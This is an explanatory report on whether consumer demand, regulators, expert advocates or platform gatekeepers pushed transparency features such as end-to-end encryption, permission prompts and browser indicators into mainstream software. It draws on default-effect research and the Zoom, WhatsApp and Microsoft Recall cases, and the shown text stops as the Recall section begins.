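# Has Consumer Demand Ever Forced Transparency into Mainstream Software? Encryption, App Permissions, Browser Indicators and AI Reasoning

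## Transparency properties, defaults and the four sources of pressure

A transparency property is a technical feature of software that lets people outside the company that made it see or verify what the software does, or who can read the data it handles. Examples include the padlock that browsers have long shown beside a web address, the box on a phone that asks whether an app may use the microphone, and the public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that tie websites' names to their encryption keys. Most software offers little of this kind. Users of a messaging or map app see a screen, and the rest happens in code they cannot read or on servers they never see.

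Over the past two decades, several of these features have moved from specialist tools into products with hundreds of millions of users. A common explanation is that users came to care about privacy and security, and companies gave them what they wanted. Other explanations credit regulators, researchers and campaigners, or the few companies that control browsers and phone operating systems. The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence because many AI models write out long working before they answer. Anyone who hopes that customers will insist on seeing that working is relying on the first explanation.

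### Signals, controls and records

Some transparency properties are signals, which show the user something about the state of the software. Others are controls, which let the user change what the software does, or records, which leave evidence that an expert can audit. A phone can have all three for its microphone. The light that comes on when the microphone is live is a signal, the permission that keeps an app from using it is a control, and a log of which apps used it and when is a record.

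This division borrows from academic work on "transparency-enhancing technologies", tools that give people insight into what a company does with their data. Zimmermann's *A Categorization of Transparency-Enhancing Technologies* (2015) reviews earlier attempts to classify them. One of these, by Hedbom, separates promises, read-only tools and interactive tools, and also separates tools for the people whose data is at stake from tools for auditors. Signals correspond roughly to the read-only tools, controls to the interactive ones and records to the tools for auditors. The fit is loose, since users and auditors can use the same log. Zimmermann also distinguishes tools that actively notify the user from tools the user has to seek out. This difference matters a good deal for consumer demand, because a dashboard three menus deep reaches only people who are already curious about its contents.

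Hedbom's "promises" are statements about what a company intends to do with data that users cannot check automatically. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) similarly distinguishes tools that rely on the provider's declarations from tools that extract the information themselves. Signals of the two kinds can look equally reliable on screen. A browser determines for itself whether a connection is encrypted, whereas a privacy label in an app store may only repeat what the developer typed into a form.

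End-to-end encryption fits the scheme awkwardly because, strictly speaking, it is a confidentiality property. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the messages, so the company carrying them cannot read them, but this gives nobody any insight into the company's conduct. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), an expired draft written for the engineers who set internet standards, requires such a system to keep outsiders from reading messages, let the recipient detect any change made on the way, let the two ends verify each other's identity, and prevent a thief who later breaks into a device from using what is there to unlock messages captured earlier.

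Users can see none of that. A message the provider can read looks exactly like one it cannot. End-to-end encryption belongs alongside padlocks and permission boxes because it is a technical promise about who can read the user's data, and the user cannot easily check it. Knodel concedes that most users could not analyse an app's source code even if they had it, and relies on technical communities to do so for them. Even experts find this harder when the maker keeps the code closed, as WhatsApp's does. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, argues that secretly copying everyone's messages would almost certainly leave traces in the app that people download, and that specialists could find them by taking the app apart. This is a good reason to doubt the wilder suspicions, but it concerns what specialists could do with a lot of time, and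 ordinary users still have to trust that somebody has looked. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections* (2026) reports that Texas sued Meta, WhatsApp's owner, alleging that it can read the messages, and that Meta denied it, a dispute no user could settle by opening the app.

### Who presses, and through whom

Consumer demand means pressure from ordinary users that a company can count: they leave, pay, switch a feature on, or complain in large numbers. A survey in which people say they value privacy is evidence about attitudes, and a company can ignore it without consequence until some of those people act.

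Regulators can fine a company or forbid a practice. Expert advocates are the researchers, engineers, journalists and campaign groups who press for a property on users' behalf. They usually lack regulators' powers, but they can find and publish a fault or design the fix. Platform competition is the pressure on a company when a rival has a property that it lacks. It overlaps with consumer demand, because a rival's feature is a threat only if some users might switch for it. The two can be distinguished when companies match each other's features even though hardly any users switch.

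Much of this pressure reaches software makers through gatekeepers, which are companies, such as browser or phone-system makers, whose rules other software makers must follow to reach users. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) defines a gatekeeper more narrowly, as a company with a significant impact on the EU market, an entrenched position, and a service that is "an important gateway for business users to reach end users". The law presumes that a service is such a gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union, and the services it covers include operating systems and browsers. A browser maker that doesn't meet the legal definition is still a gatekeeper in the broader sense to every website its users visit.

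Gatekeepers attract pressure because they can change thousands of products with one rule. A campaigner can try to persuade one browser team instead of spending years persuading a million website owners. But gatekeepers have their own interests. Since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (2025), from the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), describes how little of that request the app's publisher controls. Apple fixes the layout and the main question, and the publisher may add a short explanation. Apple also warns that it may reject apps that identify devices by other means.

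The French authority fined Apple €150 million for how it had set this up. Users could refuse tracking once but had to consent twice, because Apple's prompt did not obtain valid consent under EU data-protection law and publishers had to show a second window. The authority accepted that Apple may protect privacy beyond what the law requires, but objected that its terms fell hardest on small publishers dependent on advertising, while Apple had plenty of data from its own services and did not depend on the tracking it was restricting. A gatekeeper's privacy rule therefore does not by itself show that users wanted it.

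Software also has buyers who are not consumers. A hospital choosing a messaging system can write audit rights into the contract and employ people to carry out the audits. A developer building on an AI company's model can send it ten thousand test questions and study the answers. These customers can often inspect more than a consumer can, and losing one may cost the maker more than losing a thousand subscribers. If a company opens its product to inspection because banks asked, consumer demand did not cause the change, and consumers may not get the feature. The Digital Markets Act also distinguishes business users from end users, but its business users are firms that reach customers through a platform, such as app publishers.

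### The attribution test

After a change in transparency, several parties tend to claim credit. The company thanks its users for their feedback, and the campaign group announces a victory. Four questions, called the attribution test in this report, help to sort these claims.

- Which pressure came before the decision?
- Who had the power to refuse?
- What did users do when the choice was theirs?
- What happened where one pressure was missing?

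Murmur is a hypothetical app for phones and desktop computers that turns recorded meetings into notes. It has two million users. In January a university researcher publishes evidence that Murmur keeps uploading sound for a minute after the user presses stop. Newspapers report this, and 4,000 people delete the app. In March the maker of the phone's operating system, citing the researcher's report, announces that any app sending sound off the phone must show a red dot while it does so or leave the app store. Murmur decides in April to comply. A data-protection authority opens an inquiry in May. In June Murmur releases the phone version with the dot and an upload log that is off by default, and says in its press release that its users asked for transparency. Three per cent of phone users turn the log on in the settings.

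The authority is unlikely to have caused the decision, because its inquiry opened afterwards. The researcher, the deletions and the store rule all came earlier. Murmur could have survived a bad headline and the loss of 0.2 per cent of its users, but not removal from the app store. The phone-system maker was free to do nothing. Most users with a free choice stayed, and most left the log alone. The most telling comparison is with Murmur's desktop version, which no app store controls. It faced the same researcher and headlines but never got a red dot. The phone store, however, had run for eight years without such a rule until somebody showed its owner what the uploads contained.

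The dot would not have appeared without the rule, which would not have existed without the report, and neither was enough on its own. Asking what share of the dot is due to the researcher makes no more sense than asking what share of a field's area comes from its length. The deletions might also have mattered, if they made the phone-system maker worry about its own customers. We can't tell from the story whether they did, and real cases often have similar gaps.

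The test can also mislead. A company may act because it expects a law to pass or users to leave, and then the order of events hides the real cause unless internal documents reveal it. Two pressures may also each be enough to produce the change. If a statute and the store had both required the dot, removing either requirement would have changed nothing, and someone could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The groups being compared usually differ in other ways too (people who use Murmur at a desk may differ from people who use it on a phone), so the test supports its conclusions with varying degrees of confidence.

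### Defaults and what an opt-in rate measures

Murmur's log was off by default, so the fact that three per cent of users turned it on is only weak evidence that few people wanted it. A default is the setting a user has without doing anything. A feature is opt-in if it stays off until the user turns it on, and opt-out if it stays on until the user turns it off.

Research on savings shows how much defaults can matter. The review *Social Care Insurance* describes a study by Madrian and Shea of an American retirement plan. A year after joining the company, 86 per cent of employees were in the plan if the employer had enrolled them automatically, against 49 per cent if they had to sign up. Both groups were free to change. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis that put the average effect of defaults at 0.68 standard deviations. That is large for a change that removes no options, though the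 average may be too high if studies with null results went unpublished. The usual explanations it lists are that changing a setting takes effort, people read the default as a recommendation, and they tend to keep things as they are. A user can leave a feature off for any of these reasons even if they would have been glad to have it.

For software, the most direct evidence comes from cookie notices, in which websites ask permission to track visitors. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different notices to more than 80,000 visitors of a German shopping website. One version listed categories of cookies with a checkbox for each. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16 per cent accepted when the boxes started empty and 83.55 per cent when they started ticked, though the website and the question were the same. In records from about 2,000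 other sites, supplied by a company that sells such notices, the corresponding figures were 5.59 and 98.84 per cent. Those sites had chosen their own designs, so this comparison was not an experiment, but it suggests that the German result was not an anomaly.

Anyone estimating how many people "want" tracking cookies could pick almost any number from that range. Layout also affected whether visitors responded at all. 37.1 per cent reacted to a notice at the bottom left of the screen and 2.9 per cent to a bar at the top. Utz and colleagues also asked people why they had clicked. Of the 61 who answered, 44 ticked annoyance as a reason and 11 ticked protecting their privacy. The group was small and self-selected, but its answers suggest that a click may not reflect a considered wish.

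The design of a consent notice influences people's choices in some cases but not others. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021), 228 people visited eight mock news sites, and most agreed to tracking whether or not the notice pushed them towards it. A second experiment, with 255 people, pushed them towards refusal instead. Preselecting refusal, or hiding the "agree" option behind an extra step, shifted choices towards privacy. People had probably already learned to click "agree" to make notices go away, so a further push in that direction made little difference. Removing an easy way to refuse can still increase consent. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports an increase of 20 to 30 percentage points when the opt-out button is taken off the first page.

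The same caution applies when a company cites low use as its reason for dropping a protective feature. Meta gave this reason in 2026 for dropping Instagram's optional encryption. Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, replied that low uptake was "an expected outcome of design choices" for a feature that was off by default and available only in some regions. A sceptic of that reply might say that such figures are not worthless, and the cookie data give that view some support.

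When the boxes were ticked by default, 16.45 per cent of the German visitors who made an all-or-nothing choice unticked them. Only people who act against a default have shown a preference, so an opt-in rate is best read as a rough minimum for demand. At least three per cent of Murmur's phone users wanted the upload log enough to go and find it, but we can't tell from this figure how many more would have used it if it had been on from the start. A feature that is on by default has the opposite problem, because everyone counts as a user, including people who have never heard of it.

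## Why consumer demand is weak for properties people cannot check

An opt-in rate doesn't explain why so few people act. For consumer demand to change what a company ships, users must notice whether a property is present, understand what it does for them, believe the company's claim about it, and have an alternative to switch to. The company must then work out why they left. If half the users who reach each of the first four steps get past it, one in sixteen leaves.

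### Where the chain breaks

Many users never notice the privacy information and settings that software gives them. Android phones once showed a list of permissions (the data and functions an app may use) before every installation, but few people read it. *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy* (Egelman, Felt and Wagner, 2012) cites a laboratory experiment in which 17 per cent of participants looked at the list while installing an app, and 42 per cent did not know that permissions existed. Android at least showed the list automatically, whereas Firefox's HTTPS-Only Mode, which warns users before loading an unencrypted page, is opt-in and does nothing for people who never find it in the settings.

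People who notice a privacy policy may misunderstand it. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, cite American survey research in which 70 per cent of people disagreed that privacy policies are easy to understand. Most of those who had seen such policies on popular websites thought a link to one meant the site protected their data, which gave them little reason to look for a site with better protection.

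Switching takes work even for a user who knows what to look for. Egelman and colleagues give the example of avoiding apps that can send text messages, which is sensible advice because 73 per cent of malicious apps used this ability, compared with 3 per cent of legitimate ones. To compare two apps, a user had to search, open the first app's page, view its permissions, go back and repeat the process for the second, reaching its permissions on the tenth step. Messaging and social apps are harder still to switch because a network becomes more useful to each member as more people join. Economists call this a network externality (Anderson and Moore, *The Economics of Information Security*). Someone who leaves without their friends loses those contacts, and in interviews about messaging apps, people say they choose the one their friends already use.

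Users who leave seldom say why. The maker of Murmur, the hypothetical note-taking app, would have seen 4,000 deletions as a small dip on a chart. A price rise or an update that drained the battery could have caused the same dip.

Better design could help with most of this, but it does much less to help people decide whether to believe a claim, because a screen can present a false claim as clearly as a true one.

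### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. It uses the example of used cars, and assumes that sellers know how good their cars are while buyers know only the average. In one version of the model, with dollar figures added, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from nothing to $2,000. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price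 to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof applied the same reasoning to dishonesty. Honest sellers who cannot prove their honesty get the price of an average product, and some go out of business. The cost of cheating therefore includes the loss of those businesses as well as what cheated buyers lose.

Anderson and Moore argued in 2006 that software security is what Akerlof called a market for lemons. Buyers have no reason to trust vendors' security claims, so they won't pay extra for protection, and vendors have little reason to spend money on it. Customers do reward new features and being first to market, which they can see. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers. Anderson and Moore concede that a vendor often doesn't know how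 secure its software is. The objection is weaker for many transparency properties, such as whether a company holds the keys to its users' messages, which the company ought to know even if it may not know how many bugs are in its code.

Suppose a software buyer would pay $3 for a property such as end-to-end encryption if they were sure of getting it, and supplying it costs the maker $2 per buyer. Every maker claims to supply it, and a share *p* of the claims are true. A buyer who can't tell which ones are true will pay at most 3*p* dollars, the value of the property times the chance of getting it. An honest maker can therefore cover the $2 cost only if at least two thirds of the claims are true.

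Honest supply is fragile even above that line. A maker that fakes the property collects the same 3*p* and spends nothing, so faking always earns $2 more per buyer. If 90 per cent of claims are true, buyers pay up to $2.70, of which an honest maker keeps 70 cents and a faker keeps all of it. As more makers fake the property, *p* falls, and below two thirds the remaining honest makers lose money on every sale. Honest supply can disappear entirely, even though each real sale would have been worth a dollar more than it cost.

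An audit raises *p* by removing false claims before buyers see them. The table assumes that half of all claims are true before the audit, and that a maker whose claim fails earns nothing extra.

| False claims the audit catches | Remaining claims that are true | Most a buyer will pay | Honest maker's profit per buyer | Faker's average profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $1.50 | −$0.50 | $1.50 |
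| Half | 67% | $2.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Nine in ten | 91% | $2.73 | $0.73 | $0.27 |

An audit that catches half the fakes lifts *p* to two thirds, but faking is still more profitable, so *p* will tend to fall again. Only the strict audit makes honesty more profitable, and it must cost no more than 73 cents per buyer, which is all an honest maker has to spend on it. A badly run audit can make matters worse, because buyers who trust its seal pay more for a lower *p*. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore's warning that some evaluation schemes are so badly managed that the products they approve are less secure than random ones.

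A legal penalty, imposed after the sale, deters faking only if the expected fine exceeds the $2 per buyer that faking saves. If regulators catch one faker in ten, the fine must be more than $20 per buyer. At that rate, a flat fine of $1 million on a product with a million buyers amounts to an expected ten cents per buyer, so faking remains very profitable. A large enough fine would push *p* towards one and the price towards $3, but only after buyers learned they could trust the claims.

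### What people pay when they can compare

The $3 in that example was an assumption, and researchers have run several experiments to try to measure the real figure. Tsai and colleagues had 48 people in Pittsburgh buy two items costing about $15 each, a pack of batteries and a sex toy, from real online shops with their own credit cards. Participants received $45 and kept what they did not spend. One group saw search results in which many of the shops had a privacy rating of up to four green boxes. A second group saw the same boxes but read that the boxes rated accessibility for people with poor sight, and a third group saw no boxes. The cheapest shop came first in the results and had no rating.

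People who saw privacy ratings paid an average of 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the sex toy than people who saw no boxes. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so people were responding to what the boxes meant. INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), the publisher's announcement of the final version, reports that 47.4 per cent of people who saw privacy ratings bought their batteries from the "high privacy" shop, compared with 5.6 per cent of those who saw none.

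The researchers had screened out the 12.5 per cent of applicants who saw little privacy risk in online shopping, so the result does not cover them. The ratings came from the shops' own machine-readable privacy policies. The green boxes made those policies easy to notice and understand, but participants were still trusting the shops to follow them. They paid as if *p* were high, and the experiment did not test whether it was.

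Egelman and colleagues showed 483 Americans four phone apps side by side and asked which they would choose, without having them buy one. The cheapest, at $0.49, requested access to the internet, location and the microphone, while the most expensive, at $1.99, requested only internet access. Of the participants, 212 chose the cheapest and 120, or a quarter, chose the most expensive. Permissions were the main influence for 46 per cent of those 120, or roughly one in nine of everyone in the study.

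In a second experiment, which was closer to a real app store, 353 Android users saw a single app and said how much someone would have to pay them to install and use it. They asked for more if the app requested access to their contacts, but not if it requested their location or photos, and no permission changed what they thought the app should cost. The researchers describe their results as upper bounds because nobody bought anything.

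Small rewards can also persuade people to give up privacy. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2017) reports an experiment built into the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Randomising the order in which the wallet options appeared also affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. More information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to those preferences.

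That last result is hard to reconcile with the green boxes. Perhaps a rating beside the price helps people and an explanation doesn't, which would also fit the gap between the two app experiments. The studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

### The privacy paradox

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the privacy paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reviews the evidence for it. In one study, nearly 90 per cent of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy, but almost as many agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. In another, people choosing between two shops, one of which asked for more sensitive information, tended to buy from the cheaper one. When prices were equal they showed no preference, which is harder to explain away because the more private shop cost no more.

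In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove argues that a decision to hand over one piece of information in one setting is a judgement about that case and doesn't reveal how much someone values privacy in general. He therefore rejects what he calls the "behavior valuation argument", which holds that people's behaviour reveals their real values and shows that they don't value privacy much. Solove adds that managing one's privacy is an endless job that nobody can do thoroughly. A person who skips a settings page may have concluded that changing the settings would make little difference.

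The price people put on privacy also depends on whether they already have it. Cofone cites an experiment in which people wanted more than five times as much to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods, the ratio is typically about three. A company that leaves protection off by default, as Instagram did with its encryption, in effect asks users what they would give to get it, and people value privacy less when asked that way. The wallet experiment also supports the critics, because the order of the list swayed people much as ticked boxes did in cookie notices.

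Cofone ran an experiment to find out why people disclose personal information. He offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if a promotional website could publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if not. They could also wait a week, learn more about the website and then decide. When waiting was free, 53 per cent took the $7 at once, 25 per cent took the $5 and 22 per cent waited. In a group that lost a dollar by deciding at once, 61 per cent waited, and in a group that lost a dollar by waiting, 14 per cent still did.

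Cofone concludes that people disclose mainly because they are uncertain what will happen to their data, and less because a quick reward tempts them. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Many of the 61 per cent may have wanted the extra dollar, and only the 14 per cent gave anything up to learn more. Still, a quarter of the first group gave up $2 to keep their name and favourite drink off a website, which suggests that some people do value privacy.

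The view that demand is low is therefore about half right. Some people will pay for privacy, but usually only cents, and mostly when they can see the difference between products as they choose. Software makers rarely give them that comparison.

### Exit and voice

Unhappy customers can take their business elsewhere, or they can complain to the company, to some authority over it, or to anyone who will listen. The economist Albert Hirschman called the first option exit and the second voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

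Exit works only if large numbers of people get through every step from noticing a problem to leaving, while voice needs far fewer people. One researcher who noticed and understood Murmur's uploads could publish the evidence, and two million users who had done neither would benefit. The company could learn what was wrong from the report instead of having to guess. Other specialists could repeat the test, which would remove much of the doubt about the findings, and nobody would have to abandon their contacts to complain.

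Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. If everyone who understands encryption moves to a specialist messaging app, the company they left gets fewer complaints from them. If all the rivals share a fault, dissatisfied customers may switch between them, so that no company's customer count falls.

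Some evidence suggests that complaints from experts work. Anderson and Moore cite a quantitative study by Arora and colleagues, which found that vendors released fixes faster after researchers publicly disclosed security flaws. Attacks also increased, although the number of reported flaws fell over time.

Customers' complaints have less effect when a company can safely ignore them. Anderson and Moore compare how American and British banks handled card fraud. When an American customer disputed a transaction, the bank had to show that the customer was cheating or offer a refund. British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure, so anyone who complained must be mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security than the American banks but still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that British bank staff became careless because they knew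 customers' complaints would not be taken seriously.

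## What public protest changed at Zoom, WhatsApp and Microsoft

Zoom, the videoconferencing company, could not dismiss its critics in 2020 the way the British banks had, because its own spokesperson had confirmed that they were right. The protest that followed is probably the best candidate for a case where the public made a company extend a transparency property to everyone. WhatsApp faced a much larger protest in 2021 but conceded much less. Microsoft redesigned a Windows feature in 2024 before any customer could use it.

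### Zoom and its free users

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Zoom had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" since at least 2016. In fact, Zoom kept keys that could have opened its customers' meetings. The false claim stood for about four years. Then the pandemic increased Zoom's users from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, by the FTC's figures, and journalists began to scrutinize the company.

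The Intercept (2020) reported on 31 March that Zoom's video meetings were not end-to-end encrypted, although participants in some meetings who moved the mouse over a green padlock saw a message saying that they were. When reporters asked about video, a Zoom spokesperson replied that "it is not possible to enable E2E encryption for Zoom video meetings". Zoom had apparently been counting its own servers as "end points". The next day its chief product officer apologised in *The Facts Around Zoom and Encryption for Meetings/Webinars* (Gal, 2020), admitting a "discrepancy" between the accepted meaning of the term and Zoom's use of it but denying any intent to deceive.

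The conflicting statements led researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab to test the product themselves (*Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto*, 2020). They found that some meetings and their keys had passed through servers in China when nobody on the call was there. *Zoom to offer all users full encryption, bending to pressure* (Grant, 2020) reports that this finding prompted Zoom to promise full encryption. Campaign groups were asking for the same thing at an April press conference, but the mass petitions came later. Zoom bought Keybase, a small encryption company, in May and published a draft design on 22 May.

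The petitions were about who would get end-to-end encryption. On 2 June Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, told investors that free users would not get it, "because we also want to work together with the FBI", in case some of them used Zoom for a bad purpose. Hackett (2020), in *Why Zoom is leaving its free videoconferencing with weaker encryption*, pointed out that the plan would also push people towards paid accounts. On the same call Zoom nearly doubled its revenue forecast for the year, so it was evidently not losing enough customers to hurt its business.

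Zoom also defended the plan as a response to abuse. Its adviser Alex Stamos, quoted by Threatpost, said most abuse came from people who opened free accounts under false identities, hosted a few meetings and moved on. Security researchers were unconvinced. When Yuan said encryption would go to users whose identity Zoom could verify, Schneier (2020) guessed in *Zoom's Commitment to User Security Depends on Whether you Pay It* that this meant people who had given Zoom a credit card number.

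Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote an open letter to Zoom dated 8 June. Mozilla's *Tell Zoom* (2020) invited the public to sign it. Fight for the Future, another digital-rights group, ran a parallel petition with racial-justice and religious organisations such as MPower Change and Jewish Voice for Peace. Mozilla counted more than 19,000 signatures on the letter and 42,000 on the petition. Fight for the Future's *VICTORY! Zoom will offer end-to-end encryption to all users* (2020) gives a total of 70,000 signatures delivered on 16 June. Two US senators, Sherrod Brown and Richard Blumenthal, had also criticised Zoom.

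Zoom gave way on 17 June, when Yuan (2020) announced in *End-to-End Encryption Update* that free users could have end-to-end encryption if they first verified themselves, for example by confirming a phone number. Verification addressed the concern about throwaway accounts without requiring anyone to pay. EFF (2020) credited the people who had signed its letter for the change, and Grant's news report credited members of Congress and the public.

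The signatures arrived only a day before the announcement, probably too late to influence the phone check or the revised technical design. Yuan wrote that the company had spent the weeks since 22 May consulting civil-liberties groups, child-safety advocates, government representatives, encryption experts, its own users and a council of corporate security chiefs. The campaign itself could have influenced that work, as it had been public for over a week by then.

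The FTC's investigation of Zoom gave the company a strong reason to stop making the false claim, but a much weaker reason to offer end-to-end encryption to free users. The investigation was already under way when Yuan spoke to investors, and EPIC, a privacy group, had complained to the FTC about Zoom the year before (EPIC, *Zoom’s Additional Encryption Measures Will Only Protect Paying Users*, 2020). The settlement that the FTC announced in November 2020 barred Zoom from misrepresenting its security and ordered a security programme and an outside assessment every two years, but it did not require end-to-end encryption for any user. The FTC did not fine Zoom, though later violations could cost up to $43,280 each. Two of the five commissioners dissented, both then and when the FTC made the order final in January 2021.

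By the attribution test, journalists and researchers secured Zoom's promise of real encryption, and the campaign and the senators probably got it extended to free users. Zoom could have refused both. The four quiet years before 2020 are the closest example of what happened when one of the pressures was missing. Zoom's encryption claim was just as false in 2018, but few people outside business used the product, and no reporter had asked the company about it.

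End-to-end encryption reached Zoom users on 26 October 2020. Zoom (2020) called it "a highly requested feature from our customers", but an account administrator had to allow it before a host could switch it on for a meeting. Morris (2020), in *How to turn on Zoom’s new end-to-end encryption*, warned that turning it on disabled several of Zoom's main functions. Zoom had conceded access to the feature but left it off by default, and campaigners had asked for more. Mozilla wanted privacy to be "the default — not a luxury", and MPower Change demanded default encryption for all users.

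It is unclear whether many people have switched on Zoom's end-to-end encryption. In 2024 Zoom said that customers "increasingly use the feature" but gave no number, though it would have had reason to publish an impressive one. Institutions have not encouraged its use. Western University's *End to End Encryption (E2EE)* explains how staff and students can turn it on for all their meetings, but marks that choice "not recommended". In June 2026 the help pages of RWTH Aachen, a German university, still described it as a setting the host turns on, which prevents anyone from joining through a browser.

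Some people seem to have felt protected already. *Understanding Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Towards Remote Communications During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) surveyed people who met remotely, and 22 of 111 respondents said that privacy or security made them comfortable with the tool they used for work. Across all settings, four people mentioned Zoom's encryption as a reason for comfort, while seven mentioned risks with Zoom that they had read about in the media. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that most users neither followed the dispute nor knew which kind of encryption they had.

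### WhatsApp and the people who stayed

WhatsApp users had better alternatives than Zoom users, and many more of them acted. In early January 2021, a notice in the app told them to accept new terms by 8 February or lose their accounts. The terms described how WhatsApp shared data with its owner, Facebook (now Meta), and did not affect message encryption. The EFF explained at the time that the issue was other information, such as phone numbers and how often people used the app, and that WhatsApp had made much of this available to Facebook in 2016. That earlier change "went by mostly unnoticed", according to Be Connected's Australian government guide, *What does the WhatsApp privacy update mean for you?*

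This time people noticed, partly because they had to press a button. On 7 January Elon Musk posted "Use Signal", recommending a rival app run by a non-profit foundation. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that downloads of Signal rose from 285,000 in one week to 17.8 million in the next, This Is Lancashire reported, while Telegram's roughly doubled to 15.7 million and WhatsApp's fell from 12.7 million to 10.6 million. Some experts thought the terms were not the only cause, and that conservative users looking for alternatives to the big social networks had contributed.

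The rush was over within weeks. *WhatsApp Rivals See Nearly 1,200% Growth Ahead of Privacy Policy Deadline* (Chan, 2021) gives Sensor Tower's monthly estimates of first-time installs, shown here in millions.

| App | January 2020 | January 2021 | April 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1.0 | 50.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Telegram | 16.6 | 63.5 | 27.0 | 26.2 |

Signal kept some of its gain, while Telegram returned to its earlier level. WhatsApp had 172 million installs in the first four months of 2021, down 43 per cent from a year earlier but still more than either rival. Its installs had begun falling in 2020, before the new terms existed. Installs are also a poor measure of how many people left WhatsApp, because someone who installs Signal can keep using WhatsApp.

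Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* summarises a study by Griggio, Nouwens and Klokmose of how people responded to the WhatsApp update. About 26 per cent of the WhatsApp users in the study wanted to switch to other apps because of the update, and a quarter of those succeeded. Only 0.5 per cent of all the users uninstalled WhatsApp. In Brazil, where almost everyone with a messaging app had WhatsApp, eMarketer's *WhatsApp* cites a survey in which 13.7 per cent planned to stop using it. If Brazilians behaved like the people in the Aarhus study, few of them carried out the plan.

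The researchers mainly blame network effects, along with functions that other apps lacked and a sense of losing control over which contacts were on which app. To see how strong network effects can be, suppose that 26 per cent of people want to leave and that each decides independently. If someone who wants to leave belongs to a family chat of six, the chance that the other five want to leave too is 0.26⁵, or about one in 840. Real friends influence each other, so the true odds are better. *Narratives* (2022), a study of app reviews, quotes one person who moved because "many of my friends have made the switch and I followed". But most people belong to several groups, and one group that stays is enough to make them keep WhatsApp installed.

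WhatsApp reacted quickly but conceded little. On 15 January it moved the date to 15 May, which Vanian (2021), in *WhatsApp delays privacy policy changes after users defect to rivals*, attributed to the defections. In *Giving More Time For Our Recent Update* (2021), WhatsApp blamed "misinformation", said the update did not expand its ability to share data with Facebook, and left the terms unchanged. Over the following months it softened the penalty for refusing them. According to TechRadar's *WhatsApp flip-flops on privacy policy threats, again* (2021), users who refused were first told they would lose their accounts, then that they would lose functions, and finally that they would lose neither. The policy took effect on 15 May.

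So people who refused could keep a working app, which was a real gain, but WhatsApp did not undo the sharing it had begun in 2016. A spokesperson quoted by Gizmodo Australia credited its last concession to "recent discussions with various authorities and privacy experts", not to the people who had left. Companies have reasons to prefer that explanation, since admitting that departures work invites more of them. Still, the surge at Signal had ended months earlier, so new departures are unlikely to have caused the May decision, though they probably caused the January delay.

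Fortune (2021) reported that WhatsApp users in the European Union and the United Kingdom received a different policy, without the changes that had caused the anger, because strong privacy laws protected them. Europeans had these terms before anyone downloaded Signal in protest, and users elsewhere did not get them even after tens of millions of downloads.

Many of those who moved also didn't get the privacy they wanted. Telegram was the most downloaded of the three apps in January 2021, but its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) notes that users must turn the encryption on chat by chat. Anyone who left WhatsApp for Telegram and didn't find that setting had moved from an app whose operator could not read their messages to one whose operator could. When customers punish a company by choosing a less protective rival, other companies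 can't easily tell what those customers want. WhatsApp, meanwhile, kept growing. The full title of *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), a security study, puts it at three billion accounts.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft withdrew the first version of Recall before release, so customers never had the chance to leave over it. The company announced the feature on 20 May 2024 for a new class of laptops due on sale on 18 June. Recall took a picture of the screen every few seconds and extracted the text, so that users could search weeks later for a recipe or a contract they had seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default and presented it as private because the pictures stayed on the computer.

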